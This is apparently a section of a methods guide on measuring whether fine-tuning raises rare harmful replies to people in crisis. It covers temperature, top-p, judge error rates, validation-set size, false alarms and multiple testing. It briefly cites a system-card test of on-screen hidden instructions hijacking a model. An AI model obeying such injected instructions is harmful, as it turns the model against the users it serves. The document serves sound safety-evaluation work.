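A higher flip rate means that the replies varied more, but not necessarily that more of them were harmful. Compliance did not rise steadily with temperature. It was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, while Larsen's totals imply an average of about 6% over all four temperatures. Larsen suggests that the replies at temperature 1 may have been too incoherent to help with the request. Changing the temperature made a roughly twofold difference, as large in relative terms as the regression in the running example.

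At temperature 0, 5% to 12% of requests still flipped, even though greedy decoding should give the same reply every time. Larsen found that Llama's five replies were identical for 73.4% of requests and Qwen 2.5's for only 17.6%. The replies probably differed because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen. Some of the flips came from the judge, which gave mixed labels for 9 of the 154 Qwen 2.5 requests where all five replies were identical. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably made this worse.

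Larsen also sorted the requests by keyword, and the 15 about self-harm were the most stable group. On average, 99% of the replies to each of these requests got that request's most common label, and none of the 15 fell below Larsen's threshold for instability. This is mildly reassuring, but the 1% of replies with other labels is more than three times a harm rate of 0.3%, and 15 requests are far too few to measure such a rate. The requests also asked small models for harmful material. People in distress usually don't ask for that, and refusing to engage with them is not necessarily a good reply.

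Larsen recommends sampling one reply per prompt with greedy decoding and more as the temperature rises, based on how often a small sample agrees with the majority label from all the replies. Majority labels suit a study of typical behaviour but not of rare harm. If a prompt draws a harmful reply 10% of the time, most of its replies are harmless, so this method would count the prompt as safe.

### Other evidence on the direction of the effect

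Other experiments mostly found more harm with more randomness. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) compared greedy replies with 1,024 sampled replies to a single harmful request and found higher average toxicity under sampling in all three small models it tested. *SafeChain* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on Safe@K, a safety measure, fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Safe@K counts a prompt as safe only if every one of several replies is safe, so it can fall because the replies vary more, even if the average harm rate stays the same.

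*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the case of crisis replies because it also covers prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. Howard and colleagues tested seven models on 2,650 prompts. When the greedy reply to a prompt was a harmless answer, 0.72% to 1.40% of replies at temperature 2 were harmful, depending on the model. They consider this a low risk, but it is large for a tester concerned with a harm rate of 0.3%, and a greedy test would have measured a rate of zero on the same prompts. However, temperature 2 is extreme, and at rates this low some of the harmful labels may be judging errors.

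In a small example with one prompt and one model, Nazeri and colleagues observed no harmful samples at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1. This illustrates how temperature can determine whether a tester sees any harm, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. If they drew the same number of samples at each temperature, a split of zero to four has a two-sided p-value of 0.125.

Their own method, which searches for harmful replies and adds up their probabilities, shows the effect more clearly. For one prompt to a small Llama model, they proved that the probability of harm was at least 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ at temperature 0.2 and at least 6 × 10⁻⁷ at 0.8. The true probabilities may be much higher, but if they are close to these lower limits, no sampling test of practical size would have found harm at either temperature.

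### How top-p can delete rare replies

Many products also use *top-p sampling*, which discards unlikely tokens before each draw. The software keeps the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities total at least p, often 0.9 or 0.95. It then divides each kept probability by that total so that they add up to 1.

In the single-choice example, the harmless option has a probability of 99.7%, which exceeds the top-p threshold of 0.95. The software therefore keeps only that option, and the measured harm rate is exactly zero at temperature 1. The fine-tuned model's rate is also zero, because its harmless option has a probability of 99.4%. These zeros are correct if users' replies are also generated with top-p sampling, but otherwise the test excludes the harmful replies it was meant to count.

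The top-p cut-off can also exaggerate a change. With two options and a p of 0.9, a harmful option with a probability of 8% is removed, while one with 12% is kept at 12%. Fine-tuning that raised the probability from 8% to 12% on some prompts would therefore appear to raise it from zero to 12% on those prompts. Software commonly applies temperature before top-p, in which case a temperature of 0.7 lowers the 12% to 5.5% and top-p removes that option too.

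The average effect of top-p seems to be small. *SafeChain* found that it made no significant difference to safety. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, found mostly small differences between answers sampled with and without a top-p of 0.95. But both results are about common outcomes, and top-p acts on the rare ones. Top-p can't remove a harmful reply made up of probable tokens, but these averages don't show how many harmful crisis replies are of that kind. Larsen switched top-p off, which is the safer choice for a study of what a model could produce.

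### Why equal temperatures may not mean equal randomness

Fine-tuning can sharpen or flatten a model's probabilities, so using the same temperature for both models may not make the comparison fair. If fine-tuning multiplied every logit by 1.1, sampling the fine-tuned model at temperature 1 would be the same as sampling the original at 0.91. In the single-choice example, the harm rate would fall from 0.3% to 0.17%. Multiplying every logit by 0.88 would instead double the rate from 0.3% to 0.6%, even though the ranking of the tokens would not change.

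Changes of this size occur in practice. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) compared models fine-tuned by three methods and measured their *entropy*, the average unpredictability of the next token. The researchers had to multiply the logits of two of the models by 1.08 and 1.10 to match the entropy of the third. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, can have a much larger effect. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), the original model had an entropy of 0.47 on a set of mathematics problems at temperature 0.6. The trained model had an entropy of 0.22 at the same temperature and needed a temperature of about 0.9 to match the original.

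The first round of training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant strongly sharpens its next-token distribution. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) found in *LLM Probability Concentration* that this training cut the effective number of choices for the next token by a factor of two to five. They argue that this is why chat models react less to decoding settings than raw models do. Later fine-tuning usually starts from a chat model, and its effect can be smaller. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports modest differences in entropy between several ways of training a Llama chat model, and these differences vary with the test. Even a modest difference may matter here, because flattening by 12% is enough to double the rate of a rare outcome.

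In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues report sampling their original and warm models at the same temperature, 0.8. A change in randomness could in principle have caused some of the warm models' extra errors, but it is unlikely to be the main cause because the cold models did not get consistently worse.

For a release decision, the tester should run the fine-tuned model at the product's temperature, without correcting for a change in randomness. Users will receive replies at that temperature, and a harmful reply does the same damage whether or not flatter probabilities caused it. Matching the two models' entropies is useful afterwards, to find the cause. If the rise in harmful replies disappears at a slightly lower temperature, the developer may be able to fix it by changing that setting instead of doing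 more training. The match is only approximate, because fine-tuning does not multiply all logits by one number, and two models with equal entropy on mathematics problems may differ on crisis prompts.

### Choosing the settings for a comparison

The main comparison should use the settings that users will get, including the limit on reply length, because a test with a short limit misses harm that would have come later in the reply. Howard and colleagues stopped every reply at 128 tokens, and Larsen stopped them at 512.

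The drawback is that testing takes more replies when a product runs at a low temperature. *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot* describes a crisis chatbot set to a relatively low temperature to reduce unexpected or inappropriate replies. If that works, harmful replies become rarer and a regression becomes harder to detect. A tester could raise the temperature to collect harmful replies faster. In the single-choice example, a temperature of 1.5 cuts the number of replies needed from 7,800 to 2,900. But a rise in harmful replies at 1.5 doesn't establish a rise at the product's own setting, and Larsen's compliance figures are a reason not to assume that harm changes steadily with temperature.

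Some developers change the temperature when they release a new model. Comparing the original model at 0.7 with the fine-tuned model at 1 measures what will change for users, but it combines the effects of fine-tuning and temperature. Testing the original model at 1 as well separates these effects but requires a third set of replies.

Some hosted models don't let the tester choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 can fail if they set the temperature or top-p. Users in an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT-5 models*, quote an error message stating that only the default temperature of 1 is supported. The test then matches what other customers of the service get, but the tester can't try greedy decoding or a second temperature.

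Testing at several temperatures shows whether a result depends on the setting, but each temperature needs its own full sample. Dividing 7,800 replies per model equally among four temperatures leaves 1,950 at each, and the power to detect a rise from 0.3% to 0.6% at any one of them drops from 80% to about 29%. Keeping 80% power at all four would take 31,200 replies per model. A plan that needs fewer replies is to sample mostly at the product's temperature and use smaller samples at other temperatures as an exploratory check for unexpected results.

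Greedy decoding (temperature 0) removes nearly all the random variation between replies to the same prompt, but Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce that variation. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the variance between questions is 1/12, and averaging repeated answers can remove the rest of the variance. At temperature 0, probabilities above one half become 1 and those below become 0, which triples the variance between questions to 1/4. In a second example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, and greedy decoding also raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

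Repeated greedy replies to a prompt are nearly identical, so the within-prompt correlation is close to 1 and increasing the effective sample size requires more prompts. Greedy decoding is still a reasonable low-compute check on a fixed set of crisis prompts, where a new harmful reply shows that the model's default reply to that prompt is now harmful. Finding no harmful greedy replies does not show how often the model produces harmful replies when it samples.

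## Mistakes by the judge when harm is rare

A judge must decide which replies are harmful before a tester can count them. The judge is usually another language model, because few teams can afford to have clinicians read tens of thousands of replies. When harm is rare, even a judge that is right about 99% of replies can flag more harmless replies than harmful ones.

### How false flags swamp real harm

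A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful replies that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of harmless replies that it leaves unflagged, and its *false positive rate* is 1 − specificity. The share of all replies that it flags, rightly or wrongly, is the *apparent harm rate*. If the true harm rate is p,

apparent rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose a judge catches every harmful reply but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 replies from the original model, it flags 30 harmful replies and about 100 harmless ones, so a true rate of 0.3% appears as 1.30%. For the fine-tuned model, it flags 60 harmful replies and 99 harmless ones, so a true rate of 0.6% appears as 1.59%. The true rate has doubled, but the apparent rate has risen by less than a quarter. The gap is still almost 0.3 percentage points, but the false flags add random variation, so detecting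 the rise takes about 25,300 replies per model instead of 7,800. With only 7,800, the test would have about 34% power.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Apparent rates | Replies per model for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.30% and 0.60% | 7,800 |
| 80% | 100% | 0.24% and 0.48% | 9,800 |
| 100% | 99.9% | 0.40% and 0.70% | 9,500 |
| 100% | 99% | 1.30% and 1.59% | 25,300 |
| 80% | 99% | 1.24% and 1.47% | 37,400 |
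| 100% | 95% | 5.3% and 5.6% | 99,000 |

Missing a fifth of harmful replies reduces power about as much as wrongly flagging one harmless reply in a thousand. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles wrong flags when it estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are false. Pinterest therefore tunes its judge's instructions to minimise false positives, subject to a minimum sensitivity.

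OpenAI similarly notes, in a footnote to its estimates of how many users show signs of crisis, that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It describes a trade-off between recall (another name for sensitivity) and precision (the share of flags that are correct). With the 99% judge, precision is only 23% for the original model and 38% for the fine-tuned one.

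### Errors that differ between the two models

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, its errors multiply the true gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.99 in the example. These errors make a regression harder to detect but don't create one, because equal true rates produce equal apparent rates.

An error that differs between the models is worse, because it adds to the gap or subtracts from it. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the size of the distortion. For each model, let

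b = false positive rate × (1 − p) − (1 − sensitivity) × p

The apparent difference equals the true difference plus the fine-tuned model's b minus the original's.

Suppose fine-tuning leaves the harm rate at 0.3%, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of the original model's harmless replies and 1.3% of the fine-tuned model's. The apparent rates are 1.30% and 1.60%, almost exactly what a real doubling of the harm rate would produce. With 25,300 replies per model, the tester would raise a false alarm about 80% of the time, and collecting more replies would make a false alarm more likely. If the judge instead wrongly flags 0.7% of the fine-tuned model's harmless replies, a real doubling would go undetected, because both apparent rates would be 1.30%.

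Fine-tuning for tone could easily cause a shift of this size. It can make replies longer, warmer or more informal. A judge may then mistake sympathy with someone's hopelessness for agreement with it, or miss bad advice because it is gently worded.

Crayton looked for such errors in an experiment on conversational pressure. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, under several prompts, and an automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims. In a check of 288 replies, the scorer had an F1 score (a combination of precision and sensitivity that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. That spread could be chance in so small a sample, but a comparison of 300 matched cases gave firmer evidence. Expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage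 points when measured with the scorer, but by 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero, when measured with the reference judge. The reference judge was also a language model, so the experiment measures disagreement between judges more directly than it measures error.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that a judge can mistake a fine-tuned model's loss of capability for a loss of safety. They trained four small open models on harmless tasks such as school mathematics and science quizzes, then sent them 1,840 unsafe requests. Some models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter also answered the unsafe requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model built to classify unsafe content, flagged many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Training Qwen-3-8B on one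 of the quizzes raised the flagged share of its replies from 6.80% to 35.76%.

They recommend choosing the training settings by how well the model learns its intended task, and reporting a measure of coherence beside every safety score. A model that answers a crisis prompt with a single letter has failed to help, and a judge that counts this as active harm misidentifies the kind of regression.

The choice of judge also affected their conclusions. As training on general instructions continued, the smallest model became safer according to Llama Guard but more compliant with unsafe requests according to a second judge. Both results could be correct, since refusing and being harmless are different outcomes, but a tester who used only one judge would have missed the disagreement.

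### Verdicts that change between runs

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave five models a written safety policy and records of what AI agents had done, and asked for a verdict of safe or unsafe. They repeated each request three times at temperature 0. Pairs of verdicts on the same record disagreed 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, 5.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 6.3% for GPT-5.6-sol and 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini.

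These records were not crisis replies, and Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so a judge of crisis replies may be more consistent. But even the lowest figure, 0.7%, is large compared with a harm rate of 0.3%. If all the disagreement came from occasional false flags on harmless replies, it would imply a false positive rate of at least 0.35%.

Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy, without changing its meaning, also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, over and above the disagreement between identical runs. Both models' replies therefore need to be graded by the same version of the judge with the same instructions. A developer who reuses old verdicts for the original model but runs an updated judge on the fine-tuned one may introduce differential error that looks like a regression.

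Repeating the judgment removes only errors that vary from run to run. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues collected three grades for each reply, and the three were nearly always the same, with an average standard deviation below 0.05 points. If the judge graded a reply wrongly once, it probably did so all three times.

### How well people agree

Researchers usually check a model judge against human verdicts, but people disagree too. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to serious mental-health situations for OpenAI, and agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If there were always a right answer and each clinician erred independently, that agreement would mean each was wrong on roughly 13% to 18% of replies. Some of the disagreement probably reflects differences of professional opinion instead. "Undesirable" is also much broader than active harm,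 and OpenAI's test cases were difficult, so clinicians may well agree more often about whether a reply encourages self-harm. This disagreement is a good reason to write a narrow criterion and test whether clinicians apply it consistently.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues checked their judge, gpt-4o-mini, against two expert raters. In the published version of their study, the judge's grade was within one point of a human's 84.2% of the time, while the two humans were within one point of each other 95.3% of the time. The judge graded higher than the humans in 23.5% of comparisons and lower in 20.7%, so it had no strong overall bias. The humans differed from each other more consistently, with one grading higher than the other in 33.2% of cases and lower in only 6.8%.

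Agreement within one point is almost no evidence of accuracy at the harmful end of the scale. Only a grade of 1 counts as harmful, but a judge that gives a 2 to a reply that a human graded 1 still agrees within one point. If the judge did this for every reply that the humans graded 1 and matched them on all others, it would have 100% agreement within one point and a sensitivity of zero. Agreement would also be 100% if the judge's only errors were to give a 1 to every reply that the humans graded 2, which would falsely flag all of those replies as harmful.

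The published percentages are consistent with a validation set of 190 replies. If the researchers drew these at random from the five models' output, the judge would have graded only about two of them harmful. Each model's harm rate is therefore how often gpt-4o-mini gave its lowest grade, and it is unknown how many of those replies a clinician would call harmful.

### Why a small validation set is not enough

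Suppose a developer wants to show that a judge's specificity is at least 99.9%. People label 300 replies as harmless, and the judge flags none of them. By the rule of three, the false positive rate could still be 1%, a rate that more than triples the number of replies needed in the running example.

Showing that the judge's specificity is at least 99.9% takes about 3,000 harmless replies without a single false flag. Even a judge with 99.97% specificity would pass this test only 41% of the time, and one with exactly 99.9% would pass 5% of the time. To check the judge separately on the original and fine-tuned models, the developer needs 3,000 harmless replies from each.

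Sensitivity is harder still to measure on randomly chosen replies. Among 3,000 replies from a model with a harm rate of 0.3%, about nine are harmful. Even if the judge catches all nine, its sensitivity could be as low as 72%. A developer can add harmful replies written by clinicians or collected from worse models, but these may be more blatant than those the tested models produce.

The way replies are selected for validation can also distort the result. The scorer that had an F1 of 0.916 had an F1 of only 0.669 on a sample that Crayton weighted toward difficult replies. That sample helped reveal the scorer's weaknesses, but the precision and F1 measured on it do not apply to an ordinary mix of replies.

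### Correcting the apparent rate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for imperfect medical tests in 1978. It solves the formula for the apparent rate to recover the true one:

corrected rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the original model in the running example, this is (0.01297 − 0.01) / 0.99, which gives back 0.3%. The drawback is that the tester has to estimate the judge's accuracy, and errors in that estimate carry over into the answer. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance as

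[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where a is the apparent rate in n test replies, p is the corrected rate, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful replies that people labelled for validation.

With 7,800 test replies and a specificity known exactly, the corrected rate of 0.3% has a standard error of 0.13 percentage points. If the specificity is estimated from 1,000 harmless replies, of which the judge flagged ten, the standard error rises to 0.34 points, more than the harm rate. Collecting more test replies barely helps, because 86% of the variance comes from those 1,000 harmless replies. The tester would do better to ignore the judge and have people label a random sample of 1,000 test replies, which would reduce the standard error to 0.17 points. Roughly, the corrected estimate is more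 precise than one from human labels alone only if the judge's false positive rate is lower than the harm rate.

The corrected rate can also be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a model that compares scientific reviews, estimates specificity at 96.8% from 94 cases and sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the apparent rate is below 3.2%. With a judge of that specificity, both rates in the running example would be nearly indistinguishable from zero. If the judge flags nothing at all, the correction has no flags from which to estimate the rate. This happened in one test in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions.

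Using one validation set for both models largely cancels any error in the estimated specificity out of the comparison, but an error that affects one model more than the other remains, because the correction only divides the apparent difference by 0.99. If the judge's false positive rates are 1% for one model and 1.3% for the other, a tester who assumes 1% for both will estimate harm rates of 0.3% and 0.6% when both are really 0.3%. Detecting this difference in false positive rates would take about 19,800 labelled harmless replies from each model.

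*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a shared validation set can mislead. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with the shared validation set put it 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero. That judge was very poor, especially on Gemma's answers, and a good judge of crisis replies would cause much less distortion. But the rise from 0.3% to 0.6% is only a sixteenth of the 4.8-point gap that this judge got backwards.

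*Prediction-powered inference* starts from human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. People label a random sample of a model's replies, and the judge grades both that sample and the rest. The estimate is

human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the rest − judge's rate in the sample)

If the sample happens to contain unusually few replies that the judge flags, the second term raises the estimate. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human ones, so an uninformative judge gets a weight near zero and barely affects the estimate.

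With the 99% judge and a harm rate of 0.3%, λ is about 0.23, and prediction-powered inference gives 1,000 human labels the precision of at most 1,300. At a specificity of 99.9%, that rises to as many as 4,000. The method is expensive because each model needs its own human labels. In Fiedler's biology example, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because prediction-powered inference can be biased when the labelled replies differ in kind from the test replies. Drawing the labelled sample at random from each model's own replies avoids that problem, so prediction-powered inference is the safer of the two for fine-tuning comparisons.

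### Having people check the flags

When harm is rare, the judge flags few enough replies that clinicians can check every flagged one. With 7,800 replies from each model, the 99% judge flags about 101 from the original and 124 from the fine-tuned one, so clinicians read about 225 replies instead of 15,600. If they reject every false flag, about 23 harmful replies remain from the original model and 47 from the fine-tuned one, and the power returns to 80%. False flags then no longer bias the comparison, even if the judge made more of them for one model than for the other.

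The reviewers should not know which model wrote a reply, and the tester should mix in some unflagged replies so that reviewers don't assume every reply is harmful. This blinding is imperfect, since a warm model's style may reveal which model wrote the reply. The flagged replies are also harder to judge than average. Dobi and colleagues report that experts at Pinterest who examine false flags typically find borderline material rather than clearly innocent content. If clinicians wrongly confirmed one false flag in ten, the power would drop to about 71%, so a second reviewer is worth adding.

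Reviewing the flagged replies doesn't recover harmful replies that the judge missed. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the original model's harmful replies but only 60% of the fine-tuned model's, because the fine-tuned model uses gentler language. After review, a real doubling from 0.3% to 0.6% would appear as a rise from 0.27% to 0.36%, and the power to detect it would be about 17%.

For this reason, reviewers also need to read a random sample of the unflagged replies, but a sample small enough to read is a weak check. Among 1,000 unflagged replies from each model, they could expect to find two or three harmful ones from the fine-tuned model and most likely none from the original, too few to show that the judge treats the models differently. Each harmful reply they found would also represent nearly eight in the full set, so it would sharply raise the corrected harm rate.

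The reviewers' time is often better spent if the judge flags replies more readily. If a broader instruction made it flag 5% of harmless replies but miss almost no harmful ones, clinicians would have about 850 replies to read, only 5% of the total.

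## How small studies produce false alarms and miss regressions

A test with too few replies is unreliable even if the judge is perfect and the replies are fully independent. With 500 replies from each model, the binomial formula gives the chance of every possible pair of harmful-reply counts. Adding up the chances of the pairs that lead to a given kind of result gives the frequency of that result.

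| Result of the test | If both rates are 0.3% | If the rate rose from 0.3% to 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model gives more harmful replies | 37.8% | 68.0% |
| Both give the same number | 24.3% | 15.5% |
| Fine-tuned model gives fewer | 37.8% | 16.5% |
| Significant rise (Fisher's exact test, two-sided 5%) | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Significant fall | 0.1% | 0.02% |

If fine-tuning changed nothing, the fine-tuned model will still produce more harmful replies than the original in 38% of studies, so a tester who compares raw counts will raise a false alarm that often. Waiting for a statistically significant difference prevents almost all of these false alarms, but the tester will then miss a real doubling in the rate of harmful replies about 98% of the time.

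### Exaggerated and wrong-direction results

The few studies that detect the doubling greatly overestimate it, because an accurate estimate would not be significant in a study of this size. The smallest significant result is 0 harmful replies against 6, which implies a rise of 1.2 percentage points, four times the true rise of 0.3. The significant estimates average 1.35 points, 4.5 times the true rise.

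In 2014 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin called this a *type M* (magnitude) error. A *type S* (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction. They advised researchers to calculate the likely size of both errors, using a realistic effect size from outside the study instead of the study's own estimate.

If fine-tuning doubles the harm rate, only about 1% of significant results would show a fall, which is called a type S error. These errors become more frequent as the true change shrinks. If the harm rate rose from 0.3% to 0.4%, about one significant result in seven would wrongly show a fall. Comparing raw counts without a significance test is much less reliable. Even with a true doubling, the original model would look worse in about a fifth of the studies that don't end in a tie.

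An exaggerated result can also make the next study too small. A tester who found 0 harmful replies against 6, and took the rates of 0% and 1.2% at face value, would calculate that a follow-up needs only about 650 replies per model for 80% power. If the true rates are 0.3% and 0.6%, a follow-up of that size has about 4% power. It will almost certainly find no significant difference, and the developer may then dismiss the first result as a fluke.

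Larger samples gradually reduce this overstatement. Statistically significant results overstate a doubling of the harmful-reply rate by about 28% on average with 5,000 replies per model, and by about 13% with 7,800.

### How false alarms multiply

Collecting more replies does not help a tester who compares raw counts. Ties become rarer as the counts grow, so with 7,800 replies per model, the fine-tuned model looks worse 47% of the time even when nothing has changed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), the document describing the model and its tests, reports such a difference in a test of how often instructions hidden on a screen could hijack the model. The attackers' measured success rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when a safeguard was switched on, but that was one extra success in 2,800 attempts, and Anthropic sensibly called it indistinguishable from noise.

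All the successes in that comparison came from one of 14 scenarios, so the 2,800 attempts were far from independent. Ignoring such correlation also causes false alarms. Suppose each model gives 10,000 replies, the within-prompt correlation is 0.1 and the average harm rate has not changed. A test that treats the replies as independent is meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. If each model answers its own 1,000 prompts ten times each, the design effect raises this rate to about 16%. If each instead answers its own 100 prompts a hundred times each, the rate rises to roughly 55%.

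If both models answer the same prompts and their harm probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, the false-alarm rates are still about 10% and 42%.

Testers also multiply false alarms by running many tests. Transluce, for example, scores each conversation for 14 behaviours. If a tester ran 14 independent tests at the 5% level and nothing had changed, the chance of at least one significant result would be

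1 − 0.95^14 = 51%

Half of those errors would be apparent improvements, so the chance of at least one apparent rise is 30%. Both figures are somewhat lower when the tester scores the same replies for every behaviour, which makes the results correlated. They also assume that each test has a false-positive rate of exactly 5%. Fisher's test with 500 replies per model has a much lower rate, and 14 such tests would produce a false alarm only about 3% of the time. If the tester compared raw counts without a significance test, at least one of 14 independent behaviours would almost certainly look worse.

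Testing several checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training, creates the same problem. Comparing five checkpoints with one set of replies from the original model gives an 18% chance of at least one significant difference when all six models are equally safe. Five independent tests would give a 23% chance.

Choosing among checkpoints can also hide a regression. Suppose all five have a harm rate of 0.6%, the tester collects 500 replies from each, and the developer releases the one with the fewest harmful replies. On average, that checkpoint will show 1.2 harmful replies, a rate of 0.24%. This is below the original model's true rate of 0.3%, so the checkpoint will look safer than the original although it produces harmful replies twice as often. The developer can avoid this by testing the chosen checkpoint on new replies and ignoring the results used to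 select it.

### What corrections cost

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for multiple tests, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 14 tests, the threshold drops from 5% to 0.36%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. But with 7,800 replies per model in each category, the power to detect a doubling of the rate of harmful replies in one category falls from 80% to about 45%. Restoring 80% power takes about 14,000 replies per model in each category.

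The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of significant results that are false. The tester sorts the 14 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/14, the second with 2 × 0.05/14 and so on. The last result whose p-value is below its threshold counts as significant, and so do all the results before it.

Ibrahim and colleagues used this procedure in their study of warmth training. It suited their data because most of the differences were large, and 79% of the comparisons between warm and cold models were still significant after the correction. The procedure helps much less when fine-tuning affects a single category, because a lone small p-value usually has to fall below the same threshold as under Bonferroni.

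For crisis replies, a strict correction prioritizes the wrong error, because a missed regression harms users, while a false alarm means another test for the developer. It is better to leave the first round uncorrected and retest every category that shows a significant rise, using 7,800 fresh replies per model. A category that hasn't changed has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant rise in each round, so the chance that any of the 14 categories does so in both is about 0.9%. A real doubling is significant in both rounds 64% of the time, compared with 45% under Bonferroni. If nothing has changed, the retests increase the number of replies by only 2.5% on average.

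A tester can also avoid the problem by naming one main outcome in advance, such as all active harm combined, and treating the categories as exploratory. However, a combined outcome dilutes a change in any single category. If 14 categories contribute equally to a harm rate of 0.3% and the rate in one doubles, the total rises only to 0.32%.

### How often a reported regression is real

The probability that a reported rise is real also depends on how likely a rise was before the test. In terms of odds,

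odds after the test = odds before × power / false-alarm rate

Suppose one fine-tuning run in five doubles the harm rate and the others leave it unchanged. Before testing, the odds that a given run doubled the rate are 1 to 4. With 7,800 replies per model, a two-sided test shows a significant rise for 80% of the runs that doubled the rate and 2.5% of those that left it unchanged. A significant rise therefore multiplies the odds by 32, to 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89%.

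The table gives this probability for several ways of testing, assuming that 5%, 20% or 50% of fine-tuning runs double the harm rate. In the row for 14 categories, the harm rate doubles in only one category.

| Basis for reporting a rise | Reported if nothing changed | Reported if the rate doubled | Real, at 5% | Real, at 20% | Real, at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher raw count, 500 replies per model | 38% | 68% | 9% | 31% | 64% |
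| Fisher's test, 500 replies per model | 0.1% | 2.3% | 54% | 85% | 96% |
| Bell-curve test, 7,800 replies per model | 2.5% | 80% | 63% | 89% | 97% |
| Any of 14 categories, 7,800 replies per model in each | 30% | 86% | 13% | 42% | 74% |

Fisher's test on tiny counts has a false-alarm rate far below 5%, so a significant result from 500 replies per model is fairly good evidence that harm rose, though it gives a very poor estimate of how much. Statisticians often warn that significant results from studies with low power are usually false, but that warning applies when the false-alarm rate is close to the nominal 5%.

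Small studies do the most harm when their results aren't significant. Suppose that, before the test, there is a 20% probability that fine-tuning doubled the rate of harmful replies. Finding no significant rise in 500 replies per model lowers that probability only to 19.7%, whereas the same finding with 7,800 replies per model lowers it to 5%.

Nobody knows the right starting probability for crisis replies. Cheung and Yang's mixed results for warmth training suggest that a change in either direction is plausible. A developer who has fine-tuned and tested many models could estimate this probability better from their own records.

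### One fine-tuned model is one draw from a recipe

Training involves chance as well. A number called the *random seed* determines, among other things, the order of the training examples. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce different models, which may have different harm rates.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless sets of about 14,600 questions and answers. They repeated each run with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. These runs, plus a further experiment in which Llama trained on its own answers, produced 150 checkpoints. They sent each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and used a judge model to determine how many the checkpoint fulfilled.

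Training on the human-written answers made both open models substantially more compliant with every seed, but the size of the increase varied. The widest gap in the study was nine points: after four passes through one dataset, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. If chance in the replies were the only cause, the highest and lowest results from five tests of 440 requests would typically differ by less than five points. As the widest gap, nine points overstates the usual effect of the seed, but some variation between seeds remained at temperature 0, where chance in the replies plays little part.

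Fraser and colleagues also tested single models five times each at a temperature of 0.7. Scores varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals, and by enough that a lucky or unlucky run could change a researcher's interpretation. The study used small models and requests that a model should refuse, and fulfilment rates were far above any realistic harm rate for crisis replies, so the results can't be scaled down to estimate the rate of rare harm.

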